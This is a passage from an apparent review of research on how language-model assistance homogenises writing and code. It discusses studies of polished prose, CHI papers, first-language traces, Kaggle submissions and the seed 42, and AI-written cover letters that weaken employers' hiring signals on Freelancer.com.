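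These figures probably overstate how much information the polishing destroyed. The programs learned their rules from unpolished text, so, like the program that matched van Nuenen's rewrites to their originals, they can fail when a model shifts everyone's style in the same way, even if the differences between authors remain. Programs trained on polished texts might recover some of the lost accuracy, but the researchers do not report such a test. They also kept only programs that beat chance on the originals, which inflates the original scores because some of those programs did well by luck.

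The errors fit this explanation. On polished texts, the programs predicted "older", "Democrat" and "male" more often than on the originals, underestimated authors' empathy and extraversion, and overestimated their concern with morality. Sourati and colleagues conclude that the models push writing towards the style of particular groups. The political results may have another explanation. The speeches come from a collection spanning the 1870s to the 2010s, and the researchers balanced their sample by age, gender and party but do not mention balancing it by period. A model that modernises an early speech may make the speaker look like a member of whichever party dominates the more recent part of the sample.

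The last part of the study looks at individual word cues. In the original speeches, women used more negative emotion words than men, but the difference was no longer significant after polishing. Other cues remained, such as the correlation between neuroticism and negative emotion words, which was 0.190 before polishing and 0.199 after.

Some of the cues that the paper counts as lost hardly changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns fell from 0.064 to 0.055, and the one between loyalty and words about friends fell from 0.075 to 0.060. Both were so weak that a tiny decrease made them statistically insignificant. The strongest links in the paper remained intact.

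Whether losing these cues is bad depends on who would have used them. Psychologists look for signs of depression in people's language, and polished text may hide those signs. It may also make it harder for an employer to guess an applicant's age from a letter.

### Forty-four years of CHI papers

The arXiv series starts in 2018, so its baseline before ChatGPT is only five years long. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analyses the full text of 14,262 papers from 1982 to 2026 from CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction.

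To compare two years, they used Burrows's Delta, a standard measure in authorship research. It relies on function words such as "of" and "the", which say little about a paper's topic. For each of $K$ function words, let $z_{ka}$ be its frequency in year $a$, in standard deviations from its average over all years. The distance between years $a$ and $b$ is

$$\Delta(a,b) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lvert z_{ka} - z_{kb} \rvert$$

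The distance between neighbouring years was not unusually large after ChatGPT's release. It was typically 0.87 up to 2020 and 0.76 afterwards, and the distance between 2022 and 2023 was the smallest on record. But the distance between 2016 and 2026 was 1.365, the largest for any ten-year span. The next largest was 1.124, between 1982 and 1992.

These results are compatible because small changes in the same direction add up, while random ones cancel out. A study that compared only 2022 with 2023 would have found nothing. Much of the distance between neighbouring years is probably noise, since the researchers drew only 29 papers at a time from each year to match the smallest conference.

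Kosch and colleagues argue that language models accelerated a change already under way. They estimate that word length began to rise around 2021 or 2022, but the first CHI papers that could have been drafted with ChatGPT appeared in 2024, because the deadline for the 2023 conference fell before ChatGPT's release. CHI replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021, which could have affected the writing.

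The yearly figures suggest a larger role for the period after ChatGPT than the estimated starting date does.

| Typical CHI paper | 2020 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average word length (letters) | 5.3 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Share of words that carry content | 58.6% | 58.7% | 63.2% |
| Variety of vocabulary (MTLD score) | 93.6 | 91.8 | 128.9 |
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 32.3 | 28.3 | 18.6 |

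Reading ease was already falling before 2023, but nearly all of the increase in the share of content words and the variety of vocabulary came afterwards. The last column calls for some caution because several measures changed most in 2026, a year the researchers treat as provisional. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) found a similar shift towards longer words and harder text in more than 600,000 abstracts from computer science, statistics, biology and medicine.

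Kosch and colleagues also conclude that CHI writing did not become homogenised, which they say contradicts Sourati and colleagues. Their main evidence is that vocabulary became more varied and sentence lengths stayed as irregular as before. But both measures describe variety within a paper, and papers that each have a rich vocabulary can still resemble one another, as van Nuenen's rewritten stories did. Sourati and colleagues also found that average complexity rose while the differences between texts shrank, so the two studies agree more than they seem to.

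One of the CHI measures compares papers with each other by counting the four-word phrases that appear in at least two of 25 papers taken from each year. These shared phrases made up an average of 0.39% of all distinct four-word phrases from 2009 to 2020. The share was between 0.42% and 0.45% in every year from 2021 to 2025, then returned to 0.39% in 2026. The rise was small, began before ChatGPT and disappeared when AI use was probably at its highest, so it gives little support to the idea that models spread stock phrases.

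An earlier version of this analysis was wrong because it included a copyright notice. The publisher prints the same permission text on the first page of many papers, and in 2020 the most widely shared phrases came from that text.

The rise and fall of "delve" suggests that authors have not permanently adopted the models' vocabulary. The word appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. Kosch and colleagues think that newer models stopped overusing it. Authors may also have started to delete it once it became known as a sign of AI. Either way, a habit that people had learned should have lasted longer. "Underscore", by contrast, kept rising over the same years, from 0.12 to 0.83 and then 1.23.

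### Traces of a first language

Language models could have an especially large effect on researchers who write in English as a second language. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* tests whether a program can still identify an author's first language from an English abstract. If the writing of authors from different countries is converging, the program should do worse on recent papers.

The study covers American and British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Its two researchers trained two language models on 1,600 arXiv abstracts, then tested them on 1,200 abstracts about language processing from three periods. The first ends in 2015, before neural machine translation became widely available. The second runs from 2016 to 2022, and the third from 2023 to 2025.

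| Program (F1 score) | Up to 2015 | 2016–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.726 | 0.637 | 0.620 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.715 | 0.614 | 0.598 |

Most of the decline in accuracy came before ChatGPT, and only that earlier decline is statistically significant. The study suggests that neural machine translation had already begun to reduce the differences.

This does not show that language models had little effect. Each period has only 400 abstracts, so the test could easily miss a fall of five percentage points in accuracy. The last period is also much shorter than the others, which leaves less time for change. But the programs learned from abstracts written no later than 2021, and may do worse on recent ones simply because the field has moved on.

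The results behind the average vary widely between languages. Qwen3's score for Japanese authors fell from 0.758 to 0.553 and then to 0.462. Gemma 3's score for British authors fell from 0.565 to 0.235, mostly because it misclassified them as American. But Chinese authors were about as easy to recognise in the last period as in the first, and the results for French authors were mixed. A possible explanation in the study is that Chinese researchers use Chinese models, which may leave different traces, but the study has no data on which tools anyone used.

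Native and non-native authors may both be moving towards a more compressed style, so it is not clear that non-native authors are simply moving towards native English. In the last period, abstracts by European authors used fewer articles ("a" and "the") than before, which brought them closer to abstracts by East Asian authors. The share of content words rose in every group, including Americans. CHI papers changed in a similar way. Kosch and colleagues give the example of "adaptation of the user interface" becoming "user interface adaptation", which drops an article and a preposition.

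*Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) compared papers from outside the United States that showed signs of AI assistance with papers from the same journal and year that did not. The AI-assisted papers became more similar to American scientific writing, but only by 0.15% in 2023 and 0.4% in 2024.

A rewriting experiment in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* produced much larger effects. When GPT-4o rewrote the oldest abstracts, Qwen3's score fell from 0.726 to 0.462. Qwen3 recognised 56% of the British abstracts before rewriting and 11% afterwards, and it labelled more texts from other groups as American. As with the personality tests, the model was trained on unpolished abstracts, so some traces may survive in a form it does not recognise.

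### Following the same authors

The studies of archives, CHI papers and native-language traces all compare one set of texts with a later set, mostly by different people. Such repeated cross-sections can show that the texts in a field have become more alike, but not whether any individual's writing changed, because the mix of authors changes too. CHI published 637 papers in 2022 and 1,703 in 2026, so many of the recent authors must be new. Kosch and colleagues mention same-author controls early in their paper, but say in their limitations that they did not compare the same authors over time.

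AI use can also change how much different researchers contribute to the literature. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) followed individual researchers and found that they published more after they began to use language models, with the largest gains among authors with Asian names. As these researchers' share of the literature grows, its average style would shift towards theirs even if nobody wrote any differently.

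There is a further difficulty with using variance to judge whether authors have lost their individuality. The total variance of a feature such as word length has two parts:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{between authors}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within authors}}$$

Variation in a feature of writing has two parts, how much authors differ from each other and how much one author's texts differ among themselves. Suppose AI polishing reduces the first part from 4 to 3.2 and the second from 6 to 4.8. The total falls by 20%, from 10 to 8, and texts by different people become more alike. But differences between authors still account for 40% of the total, so on this feature each author remains as recognisable as before. Sourati and colleagues report only the total.

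Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026), in *When Writing Style Drifts*, tested whether a program could tell if two texts from a German fan fiction site were by the same person. If AI had made authors hard to tell apart, the program should have done worse on texts from 2023 to 2025 than on earlier ones. Its performance did not consistently decline, and on forum posts it did best in the most recent period. However, the researchers do not know who used AI, and fan fiction writers tend to be hostile to it, so there may have been little effect to find.

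The same study shows how much people's writing changes anyway. The program scored 0.90 for reviews written less than a year apart and 0.69 for reviews written nine to ten years apart. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) also found that authors drift steadily away from their early style, in sources including Reddit and Wikipedia.

Separating AI users from non-users is useful, but comparisons are difficult because the two groups can also differ in field and seniority. Cong and Zhu (2025), in *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing*, trained programs to recognise abstracts revised by GPT-3.5 and applied them to 627,000 arXiv papers from 2021 to 2023. By the end of 2023, the programs flagged 22% of computer science abstracts as GPT-revised, compared with 3.5% in mathematics. Junior researchers used GPT almost three times as often as senior ones.

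Cong and Zhu report that adopters' writing moved towards GPT's style after ChatGPT's release, while other authors' writing changed little. This is partly true by definition, because Cong and Zhu identified adopters by their GPT-like writing. Using records of who had access to a tool, as the customer support study did, would avoid this circularity.

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) includes the closest thing to a study of individual journalists. It follows ten veteran reporters who published both before and after ChatGPT's release. A detection program attributed none of their earlier articles to AI, but flagged 40% of those from 2025 as wholly or partly AI-written. None of the ten disclosed AI use to readers. The researchers chose these reporters because several of their recent articles looked AI-written, so the 40% figure can't be applied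 to reporters in general. The researchers also didn't measure whether the ten reporters' writing had become more alike, although they had already collected the articles needed to do so.

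## Competition code

The studies of news and research papers mostly could not show whether people had begun to think alike or only to phrase things alike. The two are easier to separate in computer code, because a programmer can rename every variable in a program without changing what it does. Burtch used this to study Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning contests in which everyone works on the same well-defined task and competes for the best score on a leaderboard.

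Many contestants publish their code on the site. Burtch collected 61,565 of these submissions, by 28,926 people in 285 contests from 2019 to mid-2026. He left out practice contests and copies of other people's programs. To measure similarity, he compared each contestant's last submission before the deadline only with others in the same contest.

### Separating wording from approach

Burtch removed all comments to analyse only the code. He then used TF-IDF to compare the code's surface wording and an embedding model, Voyage code-3, to compare its approach.

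The table gives the average distance (one minus cosine similarity) between pairs of the 25 artificial programs Burtch used to check these measures.

| Pair of programs | Approach (Voyage) | Surface (TF-IDF) |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, different names | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Different method, same names | 0.27 | 0.10 |

These artificial programs differed only in method and names, while real ones differ in many ways. Real submissions to the same contest had an average Voyage distance of about 0.56, twice that of artificial programs with different methods. If the two figures are on the same scale, much of the distance between real submissions comes from differences other than method, perhaps including whether a program explores the data or trains a model on it.

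Programs can be fairly close together on average and still vary in many different ways. Burtch therefore also calculated the effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a contest's programs vary:

$$R = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Bigr)$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the variation that lies along direction $k$. $R$ is 1 if the programs differ along only one direction, and 10 if the variation is spread evenly over ten. Larger groups tend to vary in more directions, so he always used samples of 50 programs per contest.

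### The number 42

Machine-learning programs often use random numbers, for example to split data into two parts. Programmers can fix the starting point, called the seed, so that the program gives the same result every time. Most think it doesn't matter which value they use. The number 42 was already popular because of a joke in Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

When ChatGPT came out, about 42% of the Kaggle submissions that set a seed used the number 42 as a seed at least once. By May 2026 the share was 91.9%. It grew by 0.3 percentage points a month before the release and by about 1.2 points a month afterwards. (The paper's text gives the later figure as 0.92, but that is the increase in the monthly rate.) Burtch found almost the same acceleration in machine-learning code on GitHub.

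The timing suggests that AI assistants made an existing habit nearly universal. This habit does not show that people solve problems in the same way, so Burtch replaced every seed with the same placeholder before measuring similarity.

### What converged

The table shows the main results. The first two columns are calculated from Burtch's regression, and the last gives the change in the monthly trend after ChatGPT's release, with its 95% confidence interval.

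| | At release | Mid-2026 | Change in trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface distance | 0.78 | 0.71 | −0.0017 (−0.0029 to −0.0005) |
| Approach distance | 0.56 | 0.56 | −0.0007 (−0.0021 to 0.0006) |
| Surface effective rank | 33 | 28 | −0.160 (−0.239 to −0.081) |
| Approach effective rank | 25 | 26 | +0.044 (−0.019 to 0.106) |

Submissions became more alike in wording, but there was no statistically significant change in how similar their approaches were. The interval for approach distance includes −0.0017, the estimate for surface distance, so on this measure alone, approaches could have been converging as fast as wording.

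Other results make that less likely. If anything, the effective rank for approach rose slightly. With a second embedding model, Cohere Embed v4, the estimated change in approach distance was +0.0003, and its interval excludes −0.0017.

Burtch also used TF-IDF alone to find which parts of the code had converged. Variable names became more alike, as did the names of libraries (packages of ready-made code) and commands for routine jobs such as loading data and drawing charts. Commands that call a machine-learning algorithm did not converge significantly. These results support the main conclusion without relying on an embedding model. Convergence was strongest among programs that were already conventional, and the most unusual programs stayed about as unusual as before.

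Two problems from the Reddit reanalysis could affect these results too. For the distance measures, Burtch subtracted the average embedding and rescaled the rest, and Liu and Shu found that this correction can reverse a real effect. The effective rank doesn't have this problem because he calculated it without rescaling. Program length is the bigger worry, because AI assistants may make programs longer and none of the additional checks Burtch lists deals with length. A length placebo would be easy to run on these data.

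### The same contestants over time

The results were similar among contestants who had submitted code before ChatGPT's release. In a model with a fixed effect for each person, their average surface distance from others in the same contest had fallen by 0.032 by the first half of 2026 (p = 0.04). Their average distance in approach had hardly changed (−0.002, p = 0.92).

Few studies of homogenisation follow the same people in this way. But the test compares veterans with their competitors rather than with their own earlier code, so a veteran who never changed a habit would still move closer to the group if everyone else adopted it. The result shows that newcomers' own code does not account for all of the convergence, but it does not show how much any veteran's style changed.

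Burtch also trained a program to recognise comments written by language models, using human comments from before ChatGPT and solutions that four models wrote for the same contests. He then compared submissions by the same person, adjusting for the contest. A submission with the program's highest possible AI score was 12.5 percentage points more likely to use seed 42 than one with the lowest.

### AI use and similarity of approach

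A result from the comment detector also complicates the paper's main finding. In contests where the share of submissions with AI-written comments was ten percentage points higher, surface distance was 0.017 lower and approach distance was 0.009 lower. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.028 for approach). Burtch adjusted each measure for the other, so shared wording does not easily explain the lower approach distance. The share of submissions with AI-written comments had no significant link with the effective rank for approach.

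This is consistent with the flat trend. The detector flagged about 1% of submissions at first and 17% by mid-2026. At 0.009 per ten percentage points, that increase would reduce approach distance by 0.014, or about 0.0003 a month. The trend analysis was too imprecise to detect such a small change.

The link may not be causal, because AI use could be more common in contests where fewer approaches work. The detector also misses anyone who deletes the model's comments, so actual AI use was probably higher than measured. The safest conclusion is that wording clearly converged, while approaches converged less or not at all.

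### Choices left to the model

Burtch attributes the pattern to what contestants ask the model for. They may tell it which algorithm to use without mentioning the seed or how to load the data. The choices they specify remain varied, while the ones they leave open converge on the model's defaults.

Tests of the models themselves support the second half of this account. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) gave eight older models 525 Python tasks without naming a library. The models used NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. A smaller test, *Nobody asked for it* (Schipper, 2026), gave 23 models the same programming tasks. In 69 of 83 runs of one task, the models added fields that the instructions had not mentioned, for the time a record was created.

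The first half is less certain, because models sometimes override choices people have already made. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models replaced the cloud services in existing code without being asked.

Burtch also found that the numbers programmers pass to commands did not become more alike, apart from the seeds he had masked. This is slightly puzzling, because people surely leave many of these numbers to the model. Perhaps contestants still choose the important ones themselves, adjusting them to improve their scores.

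### Does the account carry over to prose?

Burtch argues that it does, and cites an experiment with 1,053 first-year university students, reported in *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked the students to recommend ways to get more alumni to buy their university's merchandise. Some classes could use ChatGPT and others could not. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer.

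Access to ChatGPT did not significantly change how much the main ideas differed between students. Burtch takes this to mean that the students came up with the ideas themselves and had the model write the prose, but the experiment does not really support that explanation. Students with ChatGPT included more ideas, and their answers moved closer to those of three experts. They also scored 0.86 points higher on a five-point scale, and nearly half of this gain remained after the researchers adjusted for writing style and for the number and variety of ideas. ChatGPT therefore probably supplied some of the substance, even though the main ideas did not converge.

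Writers also have more trouble than programmers keeping control of the content when they leave the wording to a model. One essay in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues said that the advantages of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the claim. A programmer can run a program after such an edit to check that it still works, but a writer has to notice the change by reading.

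When people leave the whole text to a model, content may converge more than wording. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compared human comments on student essays with those of six models. The models' comments were 27 to 50% more similar to each other than the human comments were. After the researchers masked superficial differences, the gap grew to between 48 and 59%. The models' comments varied in phrasing but gave much the same advice, the opposite of the Kaggle pattern. The model comments were unedited, so teachers who revise them might restore some variety.

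### Programming outside contests

Burtch expects approaches to converge more in routine jobs, where workers have less reason to look for an unusual solution. A developer who needs a bug fixed may not care how the model does it. Kaggle contestants are ranked by score, so they have a reason to try something their rivals have not. In the student experiment, ideas did not converge even though graders marked down unusual answers, which suggests that people do not always need an incentive like Kaggle's to keep their ideas varied. But the experiment involved a single short task, and people may hand over more of the thinking to AI in work they do every day.

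Wording has also converged in ordinary projects. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (Tamura and Tsugawa, 2026) measured how programmers name things in public GitHub projects. The average distance in naming style between Python projects was about 20% lower for those created in the third quarter of 2025 than for those created in early 2023. Projects that mentioned AI tools in their change records made more use of the naming format already most common in their programming language, much as Kaggle contestants settled on 42. Programmers who had worked together or shared collaborators still tended to name things more alike than strangers did. The study cannot show that AI caused the decline, and it did not measure whether programmers' approaches to problems also converged.

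In *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?*, Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues (2026) compared functions, which are small self-contained pieces of a program, within each of 50 long-running open-source projects in 2021, 2024 and 2026. Functions in Java projects were significantly less similar to each other in both later years than in 2021, while Python projects showed no significant change.

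This is weaker evidence against homogenisation than it appears. The researchers matched each function with the 20 most similar functions. For 2021 they used all of a project's functions, about 20,000 on average, but for the later years they used only the new ones, roughly 2,000. The closest matches in a larger pool will usually be closer, which makes the 2021 code look more uniform. The 2024 and 2026 pools were similar in size, and between those years the median similarity of meaning across all pairs rose from 0.29 to 0.39 in Python and from 0.28 to 0.32 in Java. The researchers also compared functions within a project, not the work of different developers, so they did not directly test whether developers solve problems more alike. Testing that would require several developers' solutions to the same task, which are available on Kaggle but not in most workplaces.

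As models improve, people may also leave different choices to them. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a system that searches for its own strategies. The researchers tested it on 16 Kaggle practice contests. On Burtch's account, if contestants let such systems choose their methods, their approaches will start to converge too, unless the systems produce varied solutions.

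## Cover letters on a freelance job site

When weaker support agents start to write like stronger ones, customers may simply get better answers, but an employer reads a cover letter mainly to judge how capable and interested the applicant is. Economists call such a letter a signal, meaning something hard to produce or fake from which a reader infers the writer's ability or effort. If an AI tool lets everyone write a good letter, employers get better letters but learn less from them about the applicants.

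Suppose half of the applicants for a job are careful workers and half are careless. Without AI, 80% of the careful ones and 20% of the careless ones write a letter that addresses the job, so an employer who receives such a letter can be 80% sure its writer is careful. If an AI tool raises those shares to 90% and 60%, the employer can be only 60% sure of this. Careful workers who still write every letter themselves lose out, because the employer cannot tell their letters from those written with AI.

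Two studies examined AI's effect on cover letters on Freelancer.com, a large site for short online jobs. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) studied the site's launch of a tool that writes cover letters. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) covered a longer period and simulated a market in which letters reveal nothing about the writer.

### The AI Bid Writer

Employers on Freelancer.com post a task, such as fixing a website, and workers reply with a price and a cover letter. The site ranks these bids mainly by the worker's reputation score, which is based on past reviews. Employers often chat privately with a few applicants before hiring, and Cui and colleagues count such a chat as a callback.

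On 19 April 2023 the site launched the AI Bid Writer without advance notice. With one click, the tool writes a letter based on the job description and the worker's profile. The worker can edit the letter or send it as it is. The tool was available only to members on the Plus plan, which cost $8.95 a month, or a more expensive plan. Employers could not see who had access or which letters came from the tool.

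The data cover 5.8 million bids by about 283,000 workers between January and September 2023. The jobs were in internet marketing and PHP, a programming language for websites, and each received 51 bids on average. About 65% of workers with access tried the tool, and it produced 17% of all letters after the launch. Of those with access, 47% used it for less than 10% of their bids and 26% for more than 90%.

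### Closer to the job post

Cui and colleagues measured how closely each letter was tailored to its job post, using the cosine similarity between the TF-IDF-weighted word counts of the two texts. They did not measure how similar the letters were to each other. They give four examples from a job to add a sideways-scrolling section to a website.

| Letter | Written with the tool | Tailoring |
|---|---|---|
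| Restates the task and proposes a method | Yes | 0.541 |
| Restates the task and praises the writer's skills | Yes | 0.354 |
| Mentions the task and ends "Plz chat now bro!" | No | 0.339 |
| Polished, but would suit almost any web job | No | 0.001 |

The third letter scores almost as high as the second, so tailoring is not a measure of good writing.

The researchers estimated the tool's effect with a difference-in-differences comparison. They kept only workers who bid both before and after the launch and whose access did not change for other reasons. This left 2.4 million bids by 3,853 workers with access and 14,395 without. Workers with access made 19 bids in an active week, compared with 2 for those without, and had better reputations. But the two groups' letters were about equally tailored before the launch (0.122 and 0.112).

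OpenAI complicated the comparison by releasing GPT-4, a much stronger model than the original ChatGPT's, on 14 March, five weeks before the launch. People who pay for a Plus plan may also be more willing to pay $20 a month for GPT-4, so the two groups' letters could have diverged without the Bid Writer. The regression therefore has a separate term for each event:

$$T_{ijt} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + A_i\,(\beta B_t + \lambda G_t) + \theta X_{ijt} + e_{ijt}$$

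Here $T_{ijt}$ is the tailoring of worker $i$'s letter for job $j$ in month $t$. $A_i$ is 1 for workers with access to the Bid Writer, $B_t$ is 1 after its launch and $G_t$ is 1 after GPT-4's release. The other terms play the same roles as in the support-chat regression. $\beta$ is the effect of access to the Bid Writer, and $\lambda$ measures any difference between the groups that appeared with GPT-4.

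This works only if GPT-4's effect had levelled off within about a month. If Plus members kept adopting GPT-4 through the summer, $\beta$ would include some of that growth. Such growth is probably not the main explanation, because the gap opened in the first month after the launch and then persisted, and because adding the GPT-4 term lowers the estimate only from 0.026 to 0.021.

Access to the tool raised tailoring by an estimated 0.021, or 0.16 standard deviations. This figure averages over all letters by workers with access, who wrote most of them without the tool. Access raised the share of letters written with the tool by about 12 percentage points. Dividing the effect of access by this increase gives the effect of using the tool, 0.177 or 1.31 standard deviations, which would raise the tailoring of an average letter from 0.11 to 0.29.

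Longer letters may explain some of the increase. The researchers describe their measure as largely insensitive to length, but a longer letter has more chances to repeat a word from the job post. Galdin and Silbert found that letters written with the tool averaged 155 words, compared with 89 for letters from before ChatGPT. If the extra words were no more relevant than the rest, the added length would raise the score by roughly a third at most (the square root of 155/89). Using the tool raised the score by an estimated 161%, so most of the increase must have another cause.

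More tailoring could make the letters each employer receives more alike, but letters across the site less alike. If two letters for the same job have similarities $c_1$ and $c_2$ to the job post, and are otherwise unrelated, their similarity to each other is $c_1 c_2$. Raising both from 0.11 to 0.29 therefore raises the similarity between the letters from 0.01 to 0.08. Stock phrases from the model would raise it further. Both AI-written letters in the example contain the words "I understand that you need to add a horizontal scrolling section to your". Across the site, letters could become less alike because a worker who used to paste the same letter into every bid will now send a different one for each job.

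Employers' writing changed in the opposite way in an experiment on an online labour market. *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, by Wiles and Horton, reports that employers randomly offered AI-written first drafts of their job posts spent 44% less time writing, but their posts were more generic and less informative. The Bid Writer could draw on a detailed job description, while a tool that drafts the description may have little information to work from. The offer also made employers 19% more likely to post a job, but the number of matches did not rise. Many of the additional posts came from employers who were less serious about hiring, so a post became a weaker signal too.

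### Weaker and stronger writers

The Bid Writer helped workers less if they already tailored their letters well, so the gap between weaker and stronger writers narrowed. Cui and colleagues measured each worker's skill by the average tailoring of their letters before the launch. Access raised tailoring by 0.021 for a worker of average skill, but by only about 0.010 for a worker one standard deviation above average.

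Some of this could be regression to the mean, if some workers looked skilled only because their earlier bids happened to be for jobs that were easy to match. The statistical model has no term for how skilled and unskilled workers without access changed over the same months, so it cannot subtract this effect. Luck probably matters less here than in most such comparisons, because workers with access sent so many letters.

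Tailoring varied more between letters after the launch, even though the skill gap narrowed. Its standard deviation was 0.135 before the launch and 0.164 over the whole period, and the rise in average tailoring is too small to explain the increase. Uneven use of the tool explains part of it, as in the earlier example of a firm where only half of the workers use a model. If 17% of letters scored 1.31 standard deviations higher than before and nothing else changed, the standard deviation would rise to about 0.15.

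Weaker writers can catch up with stronger ones even as letters on the site vary more in how well they fit the job. This is possible because the skill gap is based on each worker's average, while the standard deviation also includes differences between letters by the same worker. Someone who uses the tool for one bid and pastes an old letter into the next adds to that variation.

### How employers responded

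Before the launch, employers favoured tailored letters. Of two applicants for the same job, the one whose letter was one standard deviation more tailored was about 0.1 percentage points more likely to win it, which is 17% of the average chance of 0.59%. After the launch, tailoring mattered much less. The table shows how much the probability of a callback rose with each unit of tailoring.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
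|---|---|---|---|
| All letters | 0.037 | 0.018 | −52% |
| Letters written without the tool | 0.038 | 0.024 | −36% |
| Letters written with the tool | 0.038 | 0.011 | −70% |
| Experienced employers | 0.049 | 0.024 | −51% |
| Inexperienced employers | 0.036 | 0.026 | −28% |

The link between tailoring and job offers disappeared altogether.

The value of tailoring also fell by 36% in letters written without the tool, which is consistent with employers having begun to distrust all tailored letters. Some of these letters were probably written with ChatGPT, so the fall did not affect only people who wrote without AI. The fall was larger for letters written with the tool, which suggests that employers could sometimes recognise them.

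Employers who had hired someone on the site before the launch reacted more strongly than those who had not. Cui and colleagues suggest that these experienced employers knew the old applicant pool and so noticed the change more easily. But both groups ended up giving tailoring about the same weight. Experienced employers had relied on it more to begin with, so their reliance could drop further when it became less informative.

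Before the launch, the chance of a callback rose throughout the range of tailoring, and afterwards the advantage was smaller at every level. These results do not fit another explanation the researchers checked, that employers had only been looking for letters above some minimum level of tailoring. In that case, the link could have weakened because more letters passed the minimum, even if employers judged each letter as before.

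These results have no comparison group, because the tool affected every employer on the site. The 52% fall therefore includes the effects of anything else that changed between early 2023 and the following months, such as the spread of GPT-4. It may also miss an earlier decline, since the data start seven weeks after ChatGPT's release.

Employers relied more on reputation instead. The link between reputation scores and callbacks became 22% stronger, although the link with job offers hardly changed. Employers may have deliberately switched to a signal that is harder to fake. They may also have read fewer letters before choosing whom to contact, which would favour workers with good reputations because the site lists them first. Either way, newcomers without reviews are likely to find it harder to get noticed.

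Access to the tool raised an individual worker's chance of a callback by an estimated 0.38 percentage points, about 5% of the usual rate. Cui and colleagues call this result only suggestive, because small differences between the two groups' underlying trends could explain it. There was no discernible change in wages or in the shares of jobs that led to a callback, a hire or a completed project.

### Time spent on the draft

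Most workers sent the tool's letters with little or no editing. They submitted over 75% within a minute of clicking the button, and spent five minutes or more on only about 5%. In the experiments with emails and pitches, people usually changed the model's drafts before submitting them. On Freelancer.com, where workers compete for many small jobs, the letters were probably much closer to the model's text.

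Workers whose letters were well tailored before the launch spent longer editing the drafts. Those at the 90th percentile of earlier tailoring spent about 0.7 minutes longer than those at the 10th, and the average editing time was 1.2 minutes.

When the same worker spent more time on a draft, the bid was more likely to succeed. An additional 3.2 minutes (one standard deviation) was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of a job offer, a large difference given the average of 0.44% for letters written with the tool. The chance of a callback was 0.64 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 6.2%.

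Cui and colleagues caution that editing may not have caused this success. Workers probably take more care over jobs that suit them, and they would win those more often anyway. Editing time is also measured from clicking the button to sending the bid, so it includes any time spent on something else.

### What a tailored letter used to show

Galdin and Silbert studied why employers had valued tailored letters. Their data cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs on the same site, from January 2021 to July 2024. The jobs had budgets of $30 to $250.

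The researchers used Llama 4 Maverick, a language model from Meta, to grade letters from 0 to 2 on nine questions. Five questions, which counted double, covered how well the letter fitted the job, such as whether the writer understood the task and proposed a plan. The other four covered general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. The researchers converted the total to a scale from 0 to 18. A letter got no points for fit if it differed by less than 4% from another letter by the same worker. Unlike TF-IDF, this method does not reward a letter for copying words from the job post. In a small check, the model's grades were at least as close to a person's as two people's grades were to each other.

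The researchers also measured effort as the time between a worker first opening the job post and sending the application. Before ChatGPT, that time averaged only a minute and a half.

Their evidence that letters were a signal has three parts:

- Employers preferred high-scoring letters. A score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as a $26 lower price.
- The scores reflected effort. When the same worker spent longer on an application, the letter usually scored higher.
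- Among workers who got the job, those with higher scores were more likely to finish it with a five-star rating. Much of this link disappeared once the researchers took effort into account, which suggests that the letter mattered partly as a sign of effort.

Employers valued fit much more than general quality. A one standard deviation increase in the score for fit was worth $27 to them, compared with $7 for general quality. The paper's text describes the effect of general quality as statistically indistinguishable from zero, but its table shows a small, clearly significant effect.

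The signal had weakened considerably by 2024.

| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (0 to 18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Value of one standard deviation to employers | $26 | $15 |
| Rise in chance of five-star completion per point | 1.7 percentage points | None |

Letters written with the site's tool averaged 11.9 points. In one example from before ChatGPT, a worker spent over two minutes writing a letter that scored 14.8. Another worker later used the tool and got the same score in half a minute.

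Effort predicted five-star completion almost as well in 2024 as before, but employers could no longer judge it from the letter. Among letters written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower. Cui and colleagues, however, found that more time spent on a draft was associated with more job offers. If editing did help, it probably did so in ways the score does not measure, perhaps by making the letter sound less like the tool.

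Galdin and Silbert reject the idea that AI made all letters "look the same", because the scores became more varied. But the score, like the tailoring measure, compares each letter with its job post, not with other letters. The more varied scores show that letters still differed in how well they fitted the job, but their wording and structure could still have been similar.

### A simulated market without the signal

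Galdin and Silbert built a model of the pre-ChatGPT market to find out who lost from the weaker signal. They could not simply compare hiring in the two periods, because it changed for many reasons after 2022. The model follows the economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling, in which able people find a signal easier to produce and therefore produce more of it.

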